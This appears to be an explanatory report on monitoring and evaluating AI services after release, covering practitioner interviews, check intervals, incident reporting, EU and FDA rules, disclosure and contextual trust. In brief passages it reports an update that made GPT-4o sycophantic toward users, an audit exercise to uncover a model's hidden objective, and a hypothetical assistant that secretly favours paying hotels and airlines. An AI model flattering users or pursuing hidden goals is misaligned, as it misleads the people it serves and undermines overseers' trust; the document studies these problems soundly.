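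van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, looked at what teams do with evaluation results. They interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, in companies ranging from tiny start-ups to very large firms, between February and May 2025. Seventeen had difficulty turning results into improvements. One described getting a score of 4.6 out of ten and not knowing what had caused it. The fault might lie in the prompt, the retrieved documents, the model or a combination of them, and a single score does not help engineers choose.

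Feedback in words could be just as hard to use. A young Black woman who tried one team's chatbot found it patronising, which the team had not noticed. They accepted that she was right but did not know whether to change the prompt, the persona or the length of the answers.

Sometimes nobody had decided how to respond to a bad result. One practitioner asked colleagues what they would do if only half of the product's answers had support in its source documents. The best reply was "monitor for trends", and nobody answered when asked whether they would withdraw the product. Another practitioner said that when evaluators reported a problem late in development, the team would release the product anyway and promise to deal with the problem later.

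Twelve of the 19 began with vibe checks like OpenAI's. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that these are a necessary response to unpredictable models, and that researchers should help people do them more systematically. The GPT-4o case supports their argument, since informal testing picked up something that did not appear in the numbers. But unrecorded impressions are hard to compare with later ones. A designer of a creative-writing assistant solved this by testing each prompt on the same situations, reading the results aloud and recording marks out of ten in a spreadsheet. The marks were still subjective, but they made it possible to tell whether a later version sounded better or worse to the same person.

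Neither study gives reliable estimates for the whole industry. Both recruited partly through the researchers' professional networks, and people with an especially poor process may be less willing to discuss it. The interviews are also more than a year old. They are most useful for explaining why a team with plenty of data may still fail to act.

### Competition, cost and responsibility

The practitioners whom NIST consulted described pressures that make a careful process hard to maintain. Rao and colleagues report one participant's complaint that AI companies move fast and break things even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Another participant said that companies have no incentive to build monitoring unless customers will pay for it. These anonymous remarks cannot show how often companies cut corners, but the incentive to do so is easy to understand. When a rival releases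 a popular feature, a company can easily see what it loses by waiting, but it may never see the accident that waiting prevented.

Monitoring also takes skilled people. If the pharmacist needs two minutes for each of 200 answers, the weekly sample takes almost seven hours. Participants said qualified experts were hard to hire, and one warned that an organisation without enough of them could become overconfident because it didn't know what it was missing. Rules meant to protect people can also slow evaluation. One participant described waiting months for approval of field studies that were exempt from the full rules on research with human subjects.

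Participants also asked who was responsible for monitoring and for fixing any problems found. "If anything is found, who can act on it?" is an especially useful question when a service has several owners. If the pharmacy's assistant gets worse after a model update, the pharmacy may see the bad answers but be unable to change the model, and the provider, which can change it, may never see them. The pharmacy should know in advance whom to contact, and be able to switch to another model or turn the assistant off without the provider's help.

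In 2022, none of the engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues reported a scientific method for deciding how often to retrain a model. One team started a new round of retraining when the last one finished, every three or four hours.

A simple model gives a starting point for routine checks. Let c be the cost of one check, λ the average number of new faults per day, h the harm that an undetected fault does each day, and T the number of days between checks. On average a fault lasts T/2 days before the next check finds it, so the total cost per day is

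c/T + λhT/2,

which is lowest when

T = √(2c / (λh)).

If a check costs £400, a fault appears every 100 days and each fault does £1,000 of damage a day, the best interval between checks is about nine days. If the damage is £100,000 a day, the interval falls to about 21 hours. This calculation assumes that every check finds the fault, which is optimistic, and that the company can put a price on the harm, which makes little sense for deaths. It also assumes that faults occur at random, when many follow an update. A company should therefore check after every significant change as well as on a schedule.

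### Frequent updates or stable versions?

Engineers generally prefer small changes, which Shankar and colleagues found easier to review and validate. Small changes should also make faults easier to trace. If the pharmacy changes one sentence in the prompt and complaints double the next day, that change is the first thing to check. If it saves up 13 changes for a quarterly release, it has to consider each of them, plus 78 pairs that might be causing trouble together. OpenAI's April update was hard to explain partly because it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

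However, frequent updates leave less time to measure each version. Suppose 2% of the pharmacy assistant's answers are bad. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an update has doubled this rate, the chain needs about 1,100 graded answers from each version. At 200 graded answers a week, that takes nearly six weeks. If the chain updates the assistant weekly, it gets only 200 answers per version and can reliably detect only a rise to about 8% or more. Quality could then decline slightly with each of several updates without any comparison of consecutive versions revealing it. The chain should therefore also compare each new version with one from several months earlier, using the same saved questions.

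A small edit can have a large effect. OpenAI expected its April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, but later concluded that there was no such thing as a "small" launch. The amount of testing should depend more on what a change could affect than on how many words it contains.

Stability matters to customers who build products on a model. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and tests become closely fitted to one model's behaviour, so a newer model can break a product even if it is more capable. For this reason, at least one team kept an old model running alongside new ones. The operators of AURA version their prompts, test them and compare the results with past ones before each model upgrade. This costs money every time, but less than learning from customers that the product's behaviour has changed.

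Keeping the old version also has drawbacks. Its known faults remain, and a pharmacy's assistant that nobody updates will eventually give advice that contradicts a new safety warning. An organisation that runs two versions has to pay to monitor both. Even if the model version stays the same, the systems around it can change, as Anthropic's server faults showed.

It is probably best to let customers choose a dated version and give them several months to test its replacement, while the provider makes urgent security and safety repairs to both. Few people would want to choose between dated versions of a consumer service such as ChatGPT, so the company has to do more of this work itself. It can keep the previous version ready to restore, change one important thing at a time, and wait longer before widening a release when the possible harm is slow to appear. A server error may show up within minutes,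 but someone who follows flattering advice about their marriage may not regret it until long after the A/B test has ended.

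## What can users, auditors and regulators learn about a live service?

A company can keep an old version ready and release each new one gradually, but its customers usually have to rely on its claim that the new version is better. Patients, hospitals and government agencies each see only part of what happens in a live service. The provider's view is also partial because it often never learns what people did with the answers.

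### Who can see what

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides information about AI after release into three kinds. Integration and usage information covers which companies build on a model, in which industries, and how heavily they use it. Application usage information covers how people use a particular product, and comes from logs, feedback and field studies. Impact and incident information covers harms, near misses and wider effects, such as changes in employment.

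The table applies these three kinds to the people who might want to evaluate a service. It shows what each can typically see, though contracts and laws vary.

| Who | Integration and use of the model | Use of the application | Incidents and impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Its customers, their traffic and every change to the model | Requests and answers, within the limits of contracts and privacy rules | Complaints that reach it, but rarely what happened to the user later |
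| Deployer | Its own usage, but often not the model's changes | Its own logs, and how its staff or customers use the product | Outcomes in its own records |
| Contracted auditor | Documents that the client agrees to show | Controlled tests, and perhaps a sample of logs | The client's incident records, if the contract includes them |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Documents and logs on request | Mandatory reports and complaints about many companies |
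| Outside researcher | Surveys and estimates of web traffic | Answers to test questions, and conversations that users donate, as in WildChat | News, public databases and interviews |
| User | Perhaps the model's name | Their own conversations | What happened to them |

OpenAI both provides and deploys ChatGPT, so it has most of the first two kinds of information. Duolingo, by contrast, built Duolingo Max on GPT-4. Duolingo receives its learners' data, and the company that serves the model also processes that data but has to respect Duolingo's expectation of privacy. If a business runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no outside company sees any of the traffic.

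Auditors describe access to a system as white-box, grey-box or black-box. White-box access includes the model's internals and training process, black-box access is limited to sending inputs and reading outputs, and grey-box access falls in between. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, a company's own teams typically have white-box access, contracted auditors have grey-box access, and outside researchers and users have black-box access. Regulators may have white-box or grey-box access.

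Whether an audit succeeds can depend on how much access the auditors have. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team that lacked it failed.

But these levels don't cover access to outcomes. For example, a patient with only black-box access knows whether a chatbot's advice made them ill, which an engineer can't learn by inspecting the model's weights.

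### Why the provider and the hospital each have half the evidence

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to draft discharge summaries. On 3 March the provider updates the model, which starts leaving some medicines out of the summaries. The provider can see the drafts, but they read well and it doesn't know what the patients were taking. In April the hospital notices that more patients are coming back with problems. It doesn't know about the update, so it may blame a new rota or a bad flu season.

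To find the cause, someone has to connect the two sets of records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators get the exact version of the model and system involved, and that companies log what they changed in each new model version. If the hospital's software had stored the version number with every summary, staff could have compared patients from before and after 3 March. Investigators may also need to rerun the same version in the same conditions, which is impossible if the provider has deleted it.

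Having developers watch for drift and hospitals check safety in their own workflow makes sense, since each side examines what it can see. But this arrangement fails for the discharge summaries if neither side tells the other what it has found. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* acknowledges that "data siloes" may limit monitoring across organisations and warns that waiting for complaints or serious accidents is unlikely to be enough.

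Companies face legal as well as technical obstacles to sharing information. Rao and colleagues note that logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and that its privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Some use is missing from the deployer's records because staff ask a chatbot for help from their personal accounts.

Raman and colleagues propose that providers disclose whom they serve, or at least enough for outside researchers to study their models' effects. Deployers would disclose information about their users and about how they personalise the service. These disclosures would help researchers find out which hospitals to ask about a faulty update, but researchers would still need the hospitals' cooperation to learn what happened to the patients.

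### How can scattered reports become evidence?

Users hold information that neither the provider nor the deployer has, but one person's bad experience may be bad luck. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a way to combine such experiences. It works in four steps:

1. An administrator sets up a channel for reports about one particular system. The administrator can be the company that runs the system, an organisation that uses it, or an outside body such as a charity or a government agency.
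2. People who use the system, or whom it affects, report experiences that they think were harmful. For ChatGPT, this could include a user's family.
3. The administrator pools the reports as they arrive and looks for patterns.
4. If a pattern meets a condition for action, the administrator acts, for example by restoring an earlier version, warning staff or starting a legal case.

What happens to reports about an AI service depends on who administers them. OpenAI could use its own logs to investigate reports about ChatGPT and fix any faults, but it could also keep its findings private. A charity would be freer to publish its findings, but it would have little information beyond the reports and could not change the system.

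The third step is difficult because most people without a problem never report anything, and neither do many people with one. An earlier paper, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), shows that the administrator can still use pooled reports to detect whether a system harms one group more than others, by comparing that group's share of reports with its share of all users.

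For example, suppose that people over 75 make up 8% of a pharmacy assistant's users but 14% of the people who report a harmful answer. They are overrepresented by a factor β of 14/8, or 1.75. They may suffer more harm, or they may just be readier to report it. Let b be the most by which the group's number of reports per case of harm could exceed the average for all users. Then the group's risk of harm, relative to the average user's, is at least

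β / b.

If b is 1.25, older customers are at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as likely as the average customer to suffer harm. If they could be twice as ready to report, b is 2, the bound falls to 0.875, and the reports no longer show any extra risk. The administrator cannot determine b from the reports alone and has to estimate it another way, for instance by phoning a random sample of customers and asking who had a problem and who reported it.

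The relative risk also doesn't show how common the harm is. The average could be one customer in 100 or one in 10,000, and older customers would have 1.4 times that. To estimate the rate itself, the administrator needs further assumptions. Let t be the rate at which harmed members of the group report, as a multiple of the average reporting rate among all users, and let u be the same multiple for unharmed members who report by mistake. If t is larger than u, the share of the group that suffered harm is at least

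(β − u) / (t − u).

Dai, Gradu and colleagues give an example in which β is 1.5, t is 2 and u is 1, which implies that at least half of the group suffered harm. They call these assumptions generous, but a t of 2 is implausibly low when harm is rare. If 1% of users suffer harm and only they report, they report at 100 times the average rate. Raising t to 50 in the example lowers the minimum share of the group harmed from 50% to about 1%.

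### Would it have worked for vaccines?

When there are few reports, a group may be overrepresented by chance. Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore test each group as reports arrive. One version of their test uses a running bet like the one that can monitor a failure rate. They raise the alarm threshold when there are many groups, to limit false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm to 10% across 29 groups, the bet on a group must reach 290 times its starting capital to trigger an alarm, compared with 10 times for a single group.

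They tried the betting test on past reports to VAERS, the American database of suspected vaccine side effects. Covid-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. The test looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of myocarditis reports. It would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports.

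This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. In 2021, someone would first have had to suspect it from doctors' accounts of individual cases. VAERS also has advantages that a channel for chatbot complaints would lack. Manufacturers and health professionals must report some events, and government figures show roughly how many people of each age and sex were vaccinated. A charity collecting reports about ChatGPT would need OpenAI to say how many of its users were over 75, which OpenAI might not know.

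Comparing groups also cannot detect a fault that affects everyone equally. If an update makes a service twice as dangerous for all its users, the number of reports may double, but each group's share of them stays the same. The administrator would also have to watch the total, which can rise because of a news story even if the service hasn't changed.

### Why ask the public, and what can go wrong?

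Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that users notice problems nobody thought to test for, because they know their own work and circumstances. People posted examples of the sycophantic GPT-4o update from many settings, and likes and reposts on X crudely pooled them. The researchers think this was partly luck, because flattery is easy to demonstrate and often funny, while a fault that affects a few people in a dull way will not spread. Accounts of users falling into "spiritual delusions" in long conversations with ChatGPT appeared on Reddit around the same time and had less effect. The paper says that no OpenAI post has explicitly addressed these cases, but the company's October 2025 figures on signs of psychosis and mania concern a closely related problem.

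Pooled evidence is also harder to dismiss than a single story. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to install an extension that recorded which YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos, and that people who did not speak English were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result. The FairFare project pooled data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, which helped drivers organise and contributed to new legislation.

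The paper also makes a political argument, comparing an AI company to a government, whose legitimacy depends on the continuing consent of the people it governs. In this comparison, asking the public what values a model should have is like holding an election, and people also need a way to object afterwards. The comparison seems strongest when people cannot avoid the system. Someone who dislikes one chatbot can try another, but a loan applicant cannot choose the bank's algorithm, and a patient may not know that the hospital uses one.

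Reporting has two weaknesses as a source of data. Too few people may take part, because reporting is a nuisance or they don't know they can, and those who do may be unusual in ways that matter. People can also lie. Suppose the pharmacy assistant gets 1,000 honest reports, 80 of them from people over 75, who make up 8% of users. If a rival or a prankster adds 100 false reports under the names of customers over 75, the group's share of reports rises to 180 out of 1,100, or 16.4%, more than double its share of users.

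The chain could make this harder by asking for a transcript or a customer number with each report. But people may not want to attach their name to a conversation about their health, and a worried daughter may not have her father's transcript. It might be better to accept all reports and check a random sample before acting.

The administrator may also lack a reason to act or the money to continue. Outside projects often depend on grants, and some have disappeared. As of June 2026, Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI systems, so it is unclear how well one would work for a chat service.

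### Why a count of incidents is not a failure rate

People often compare services by how many incidents they have had, without accounting for exposure, the number of opportunities for something to go wrong. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem using self-driving cars. American rules require companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. A company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash, so more reports do not mean its cars are less safe.

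The same problem arises with chat services. Imagine two pharmacy assistants whose customers report serious errors.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported errors | 30 | 12 |
| Answers given | 3,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Reported errors per million answers | 10 | 30 |
| Share of errors that customers report | 5% | 25% |
| Actual errors per million answers | 200 | 120 |

Service A has more reported errors than service B, but B has three times as many per answer. B also has a prominent button for reporting errors, which A lacks, so users report about five times as large a share of B's errors as of A's. After correcting for this difference, A has the higher error rate, so the raw counts ranked the two services correctly only by accident.

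Even the last row may not be a fair comparison. If most of A's customers ask about drug interactions and most of B's ask about opening hours, A has a harder job. Lin and colleagues make the same point about cars, which a company can choose to drive on easy roads in good weather. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has published reports of how often human drivers took over from self-driving cars during tests, but it warns that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

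The evaluator also has to choose the right unit of exposure. Miles are a reasonable choice for cars. For a chat service, errors per answer would suit questions about ibuprofen, but delusions that build up over weeks are better measured per user. For an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls, tasks may be a more useful unit than messages.

The best exposure data, such as miles driven, usually belongs to the operator, who is also the least independent evaluator. Waymo's researchers could compare crashes in 7.14 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers because the company knew its own mileage. Lin and colleagues want operators to explain their methods and let others repeat the analysis where possible, though they don't consider such studies invalid. They also recommend deciding, before a system goes into service, what claim the data should support, because nobody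 can recover exposure data later if it wasn't recorded.

### What incident databases miss

Several public databases collect AI incidents, including one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which gathers news headlines automatically. They generally have no exposure data. Rao and colleagues also record several other weaknesses:

- Each database has its own criteria for what to include, and the term "AI incident" is still vague.
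- There is no central body to report to. One workshop participant did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.
- The databases depend heavily on news coverage, so they contain what journalists find interesting.
- Companies have little incentive to report their own incidents, and much of the relevant information is proprietary.
- A harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not be visible in any single case.

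The last weakness is especially serious for chat services. If an assistant makes a million people slightly worse at judging their own symptoms, there may be no specific incident for anyone to report.

Many entries also contain little information about how a system behaves. Dai, Raji and colleagues give the example of an entry about police in New Orleans using facial recognition software despite a ban. The incident was real, but it concerned the police's decision to use the software, so an engineer could not learn from it how often the software picks out the wrong person.

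Better records would help with some of this. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests linking incident reports to the registers some governments keep of AI systems, which list each system's purpose and who is responsible for it. It cites cybersecurity, where each publicly known vulnerability has a unique identifier so that organisations can tell when they are discussing the same one. An AI service would also need a version number, because two incidents with "ChatGPT" a month apart may involve different models.

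The databases are still useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, since one well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could start by monitoring public sources because doing so is cheap.

### What does the law require after release?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 would require some of the missing exchange of information, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 72 requires the provider of such a system to collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, to national authorities, normally within 15 days under the 2024 text. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and to tell the provider about serious incidents. If the discharge-summary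 tool were high-risk, the hospital would have to tell the provider about a serious injury.

These duties have little practical force yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as toys.

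According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 probably have nothing to apply to until the new dates, because Chapter III contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Read literally, though, the two articles could already apply, since they are in Chapter IX.

Article 85 separately lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act. Unlike the pooled reporting that Dai, Raji and colleagues propose, it does not require anyone to look for patterns in the complaints.

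Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply, including a deadline of two to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm. Shortly before the amendment was published, ComplexDiscovery reported that the AI Office's full enforcement role was still due to begin on 2 August 2026.

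Raman and colleagues criticise the code for focusing on serious incidents and malfunctions and neglecting the broader effects of biased answers. The same focus limits what providers must report about quality. A provider would have to report a death that its model caused, but probably not a routing error that made 16% of answers worse for an hour, or an update that made the model somewhat more flattering.

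American rules for medical devices deal more directly with systems that change. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. They also normally need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. Since December 2022, the law has let them submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one and what the risks are. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review.

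The maker of a sepsis model could get permission in advance to retrain it every year, as long as each new version caught at least 80% of cases in a specified test. This saves time and commits the company to a standard before it knows the results. But the permission can only cover changes the company foresaw, and passing the test does not show how the new version performs in a particular hospital.

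Few manufacturers seem to have planned to monitor how their AI health tools perform in real use, even though the FDA's guidance on medical software emphasises it. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a surveillance plan. That figure does not show how many companies actually monitor their products, because some may do so without a documented plan and others may not follow the plan they have. But even if the true share of tools with a plan were three times as high, most would still lack one.

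### How much should companies disclose?

More openness would help outsiders check a service, but it has drawbacks, most obviously for privacy. Logs contain what people asked about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and removing names may not be enough to protect them. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details in an incident report could identify the user of an AI agent even if the report gave only a code number.

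People can use a public report on how someone got past a chatbot's filters to do the same thing themselves. Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw often tell the company first and publish the details after it has had time to fix the problem. That should work for many AI flaws too, although a flaw in an open-weight model is harder to fix because people already have copies.

Companies also worry that figures on which industries use a model could show rivals where to look for customers. Stein and colleagues accept this concern, but point out that some publicity may encourage useful competition. They also warn that when governments promise companies full confidentiality, commercial interests can conflict with public safety.

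Someone also has to pay for the monitoring. Industry-funded work can be poor if the incentives are wrong, and independent groups need money and access. Voluntary disclosure is cheaper for governments than legislation, but the companies that disclose the most may not be typical. Raman and colleagues add that disclosure rules should not overburden small companies, and that publishing information does little good if nobody has the power to act on it.

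These drawbacks vary greatly with the kind of information, and they are smallest for the date of every change to a service and the number of answers it gives each month. A provider could publish both without revealing anything about an individual user. The dates would have let the hospital connect its returning patients with the update of 3 March, and the monthly totals would have let outsiders turn a count of errors into a rate. Payment companies in Britain set a precedent by giving the national statistics office combined data without details of individual customers.

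Conversations need much more protection. A contracted auditor or a regulator could examine a random sample of them on the provider's premises, under a duty of confidentiality, and publish only the failure rate and its margin of error. Outsiders would still have to trust the auditor, and an auditor chosen and paid by the provider risks losing the contract by reporting bad results.

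## Why does trust in an AI service depend on context?

A hospital that accepts an auditor's findings about an AI service trusts that the auditor examined the right service under the right conditions. If the hospital uses the service for a different job, the findings may not apply, even if the auditor was careful and honest.

Trust is an attitude people have toward something they rely on, and trustworthiness is what would justify that attitude. Either can exist without the other. Many users approved of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, for example, but their approval did not make its advice any sounder. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about what makes trust in an AI service justified, and some doubt that anyone can trust a machine.

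### Trusting someone to do something, somewhere

In *Contextual Trust*, Kearns (2022) describes lending a car to an English friend who had recently got an American driving licence. The friend practised alone until a trip to San Francisco, when he drove the wrong way down a one-way street and nearly hit oncoming traffic. Kearns still lets him drive alone in the suburbs, but goes with him in the city.

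Philosophers usually describe trust as a relation between three things: A trusts B to do X. On that description, a car owner either trusts a friend to drive the car or does not, and neither answer is accurate if the owner's trust depends on the context. Kearns therefore adds context as a fourth element, so that A trusts B to do X in context C.

This kind of trust has two conditions. A must treat B's doing X as a means to one of A's own ends, and in context C, A must have an "unquestioning attitude" about whether B will do it. The second condition comes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who describes the attitude as being disposed to accept immediately that B will do X and to deflect questions about it. For example, a climber who trusts a rope doesn't keep wondering whether it will hold.

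Kearns added the first condition because an unquestioning attitude is not enough for trust. A despot's frightened aide may never question that the despot will invade a neighbouring country, but may also dread the invasion. It would be odd to say the aide trusts the despot to invade.

The context in this account consists of facts about A and of A's beliefs about B, X, and how B has done X in other contexts. It leaves out facts about the world that A doesn't know. If the traffic lights in San Francisco have failed and the car's owner hasn't heard, the failure can't affect whether the owner trusts the friend, although it may well affect whether the friend crashes. The account therefore explains when people trust, but not whether their trust is justified. To judge that, we need the wider context C in B = f(M, S, C), which includes the actual users, task and oversight.

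Kearns argues that context is needed as a fourth element because some contextual factors, such as what A believes about B, can't sensibly be part of B's action. Other factors could be, as when "driving in the city at night" is treated as a more specific action than "driving". For an AI service, it hardly matters whether "in a noisy clinic" is part of the action (X) or the context (C), as long as somebody states it.

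### A transcription service with two uses

Suppose a doctor uses a transcription service to dictate private notes, such as shopping lists and ideas for a talk. It works well, so the doctor starts using it to write up consultations for patients' medical records. The service is the same, but at least four things have changed.

The same transcription service can make more errors in consultations than in private notes because the recording conditions differ. Suppose that it gets 2% of words wrong when one person speaks in a quiet room, and 8% wrong when two people talk over each other in a noisy one. If 95% of the private notes are quiet recordings, and all the recordings are of similar length, the overall error rate for the notes is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 8%, or 2.3%. If only 30% of the consultations are quiet, the error rate for consultations is 6.2%.

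Mistakes are also harder to notice in a medical record than in a shopping list. The doctor knows what the shopping list should contain, but a colleague who reads the medical record next year was not in the room and has no reason to suspect that "hypotension" should be "hypertension" or that the word "no" is missing before "allergies".

The possible harm is greater too. Let b be the value of the time that the service saves on each note, h the harm from a serious error that nobody catches, and p the chance that a note contains such an error. Using the service without checking is worthwhile only if b is greater than p × h, or

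p < b/h.

Context can change whether trust in an AI service is justified even when it doesn't affect how well the service works. If a private note saves £1 of a doctor's time and a serious error in it costs £10, the rate of serious errors can be as high as 10%. If a consultation note saves £5 and a serious error does £5,000 of harm, the rate has to be below 0.1%. A service with a 1% rate in both settings would make a tenth of the serious errors acceptable in private notes, but ten times too many for medical records.

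Finally, the formula ignores that the doctor saves the time but the patient suffers the harm. The patient may also object to a company storing a recording about their illness.

The doctor could check every draft while the consultation is still fresh in memory. If this catches 95% of the serious errors, p falls from 1% to 0.05%. If the checking uses up £2 of the £5 saved, the limit becomes 0.06%, so the service is still just worth using. The doctor now trusts it to produce a draft rather than the record, which is a change in X.

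### Does a system carry its trustworthiness with it?

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling et al., 2024) describes the many official frameworks for "trustworthy AI", which typically require a system to have properties such as reliability, safety, transparency and fairness. Whether a system meets these requirements can depend on what people use it for. For example, a transcription service may be reliable enough for shopping lists but not for medical records.

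Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call a closely related mistake the "portability trap". Programmers learn to write code that other people can reuse, so they may expect a system that worked in one social setting to work in another. But its designers made assumptions about the people and institutions in the first setting that may be false in the second. The paper is mainly about fairness, and a definition of fairness that suits hiring, for instance, may not suit bail decisions. The paper treats software and the people and organisations around it as one "sociotechnical" system.

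In the transcription example, the important assumption is that the person who reads the text is the person who spoke. This assumption is not in the code, so a tester who examined only the software would not find it.

In the frameworks' defence, few of them ignore context. Model cards, the standard summaries that developers publish with their models, state the intended use, and the EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by what people use them for. Trustworthiness can also depend on conditions and still be a property of the system, just as being safe for lorries of up to ten tonnes is a property of a bridge. A company that advertises a service simply as "trustworthy" makes the mistake of leaving out the conditions.

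### Trusting the people behind the service

Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, argue that users of an AI assistant must also trust its developer. They say that trust in an assistant is justified if the assistant is competent and aligned with the user's values and interests. This requires a developer with the competence, motives and commitments to build such an assistant.

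One example of a failure of alignment is an assistant that seems to book holidays according to the user's tastes, but gives preference to airlines and hotels that have paid for it. A test of whether it can book a flight would not reveal the problem. Similarly, a transcription company might have excellent software but weak security, or it might sell the recordings.

Deciding whether to trust an AI assistant requires evidence at three levels. The first is the assistant's design, including tests of how people interact with it and monitoring after release. The second is the developer's practices, such as testing by a team independent of the one that built the product. The third is governance by outsiders, such as auditors and regulators. Design is not enough because developers can't foresee every use, and the developer's practices are not enough because its commercial interests may conflict with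 its users' interests.

Trust is "justified" here when the evidence gives the user good reasons for it, even if the service later fails. Manzini and colleagues also point out that the more evidence people have, the less they need to trust.

Their account concentrates on the assistant and the developer, which they admit is a simplification, and gives too little attention to the deployer. Here the deployer is the hospital, which chooses the microphones and decides how long doctors have to check each draft. If it allows only 30 seconds, the records may be unsafe even if the transcription company did everything well.

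*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) argues that trust is a moral relationship between people, and that complying with legal, ethical and technical standards does not make a system trustworthy. The paper draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which relationships with others make someone a person. It argues that people build trust by cooperating over a long time, being honest, and repairing the relationship when something goes wrong.

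The paper applies this approach to an imaginary tool that helps doctors prescribe antibiotics. Patients, pharmacists and doctors would help choose the tool's data and decide what counts as success, such as fewer inappropriate prescriptions with no increase in delays. The paper does not test whether involving these groups leads to better tools or more trust, but doing so would probably uncover some wrong assumptions about the setting before the tool was in use.

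On a relational view, distrust can be rational even when a system formally complies with every principle. Amugongo and colleagues cite earlier work finding that people may have good reason to distrust AI because of their experiences of surveillance, discrimination or exclusion. Suppose a patient's previous clinic passed private records to an employer. The new hospital's transcription service has all the right certificates, but the patient has already seen an organisation break rules it was supposed to follow. The patient's distrust is reasonable, though it may be mistaken about this hospital.

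The hospital could let patients refuse the recording without getting worse care, and tell them promptly if anything goes wrong. Over several years, this would give the patient better evidence about how the hospital behaves than a leaflet about the certificates would.

Amugongo and colleagues accept that people trust AI more in some fields than in others, but they argue that norms such as honesty and mutual accountability apply to every use. This seems right. A transcription company should admit its mistakes to people who dictate shopping lists as well as to hospitals, although it has to do much more to correct them for the hospitals.

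### Can people trust a machine, or only rely on it?

Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. The usual test, from Annette Baier, is whether a failure could be a betrayal. You may be annoyed if your alarm clock fails, but you may feel betrayed if a friend promised to wake you and didn't bother. Some philosophers call talk of trusting AI a "category error" because a machine has no motives or commitments and so cannot betray anyone.

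Manzini and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that people can trust an AI system indirectly, by trusting those who built or tested it. Another is that people often experience the relationship as one of trust, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. They add that "reliance", in the sense of depending on regular behaviour, is not an adequate description because AI systems are too unpredictable.

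The first reply is the most convincing. The second doesn't show that trust is the right attitude, but it is important because a friendly manner can lead people to depend on a system more than they should. The argument from unpredictability seems weak, since the weather is also hard to predict and people don't conclude that they must trust it.

Kearns defends trust in machines with the example of a Tesla waiting at a junction with its right indicator on. Its windscreen is tinted, so the driver opposite can't see whether a person or Autopilot is in control. That driver goes straight ahead in either case, trusting the car to turn right. It would be strange if this trust became mere reliance because nobody was at the wheel. A sceptic could reply that the same action can come from different attitudes, and that the difference would appear after a crash, when the other driver could blame a person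 but not software.

For an evaluator, much of this dispute is about words. If the transcription service gets 6% of words wrong, that figure is equally useful to a doctor who "trusts" the service and one who only "relies" on it. But unlike an alarm clock, a live service is something the company can change overnight. To predict how well it will work next month, the doctor has to judge whether the company tests its updates and tells customers about them. That is a judgement about people's competence and commitments, so it involves trust even if only people can be trusted.

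### Why the justification has to be renewed

The sociotechnical accounts suggest an argument for evaluating a service repeatedly:

1. How dependable a service is varies with the setting.
2. Evidence from one setting supports trust in another only where the relevant conditions match.
3. Services and settings change.
4. So anyone who wants their trust to stay justified has to renew the justification.

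The first premise, that an AI service's performance varies between settings, has good support. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, performed much better in some health systems than in others. But how much performance varies depends on the service, and for some the variation may be too small to matter.

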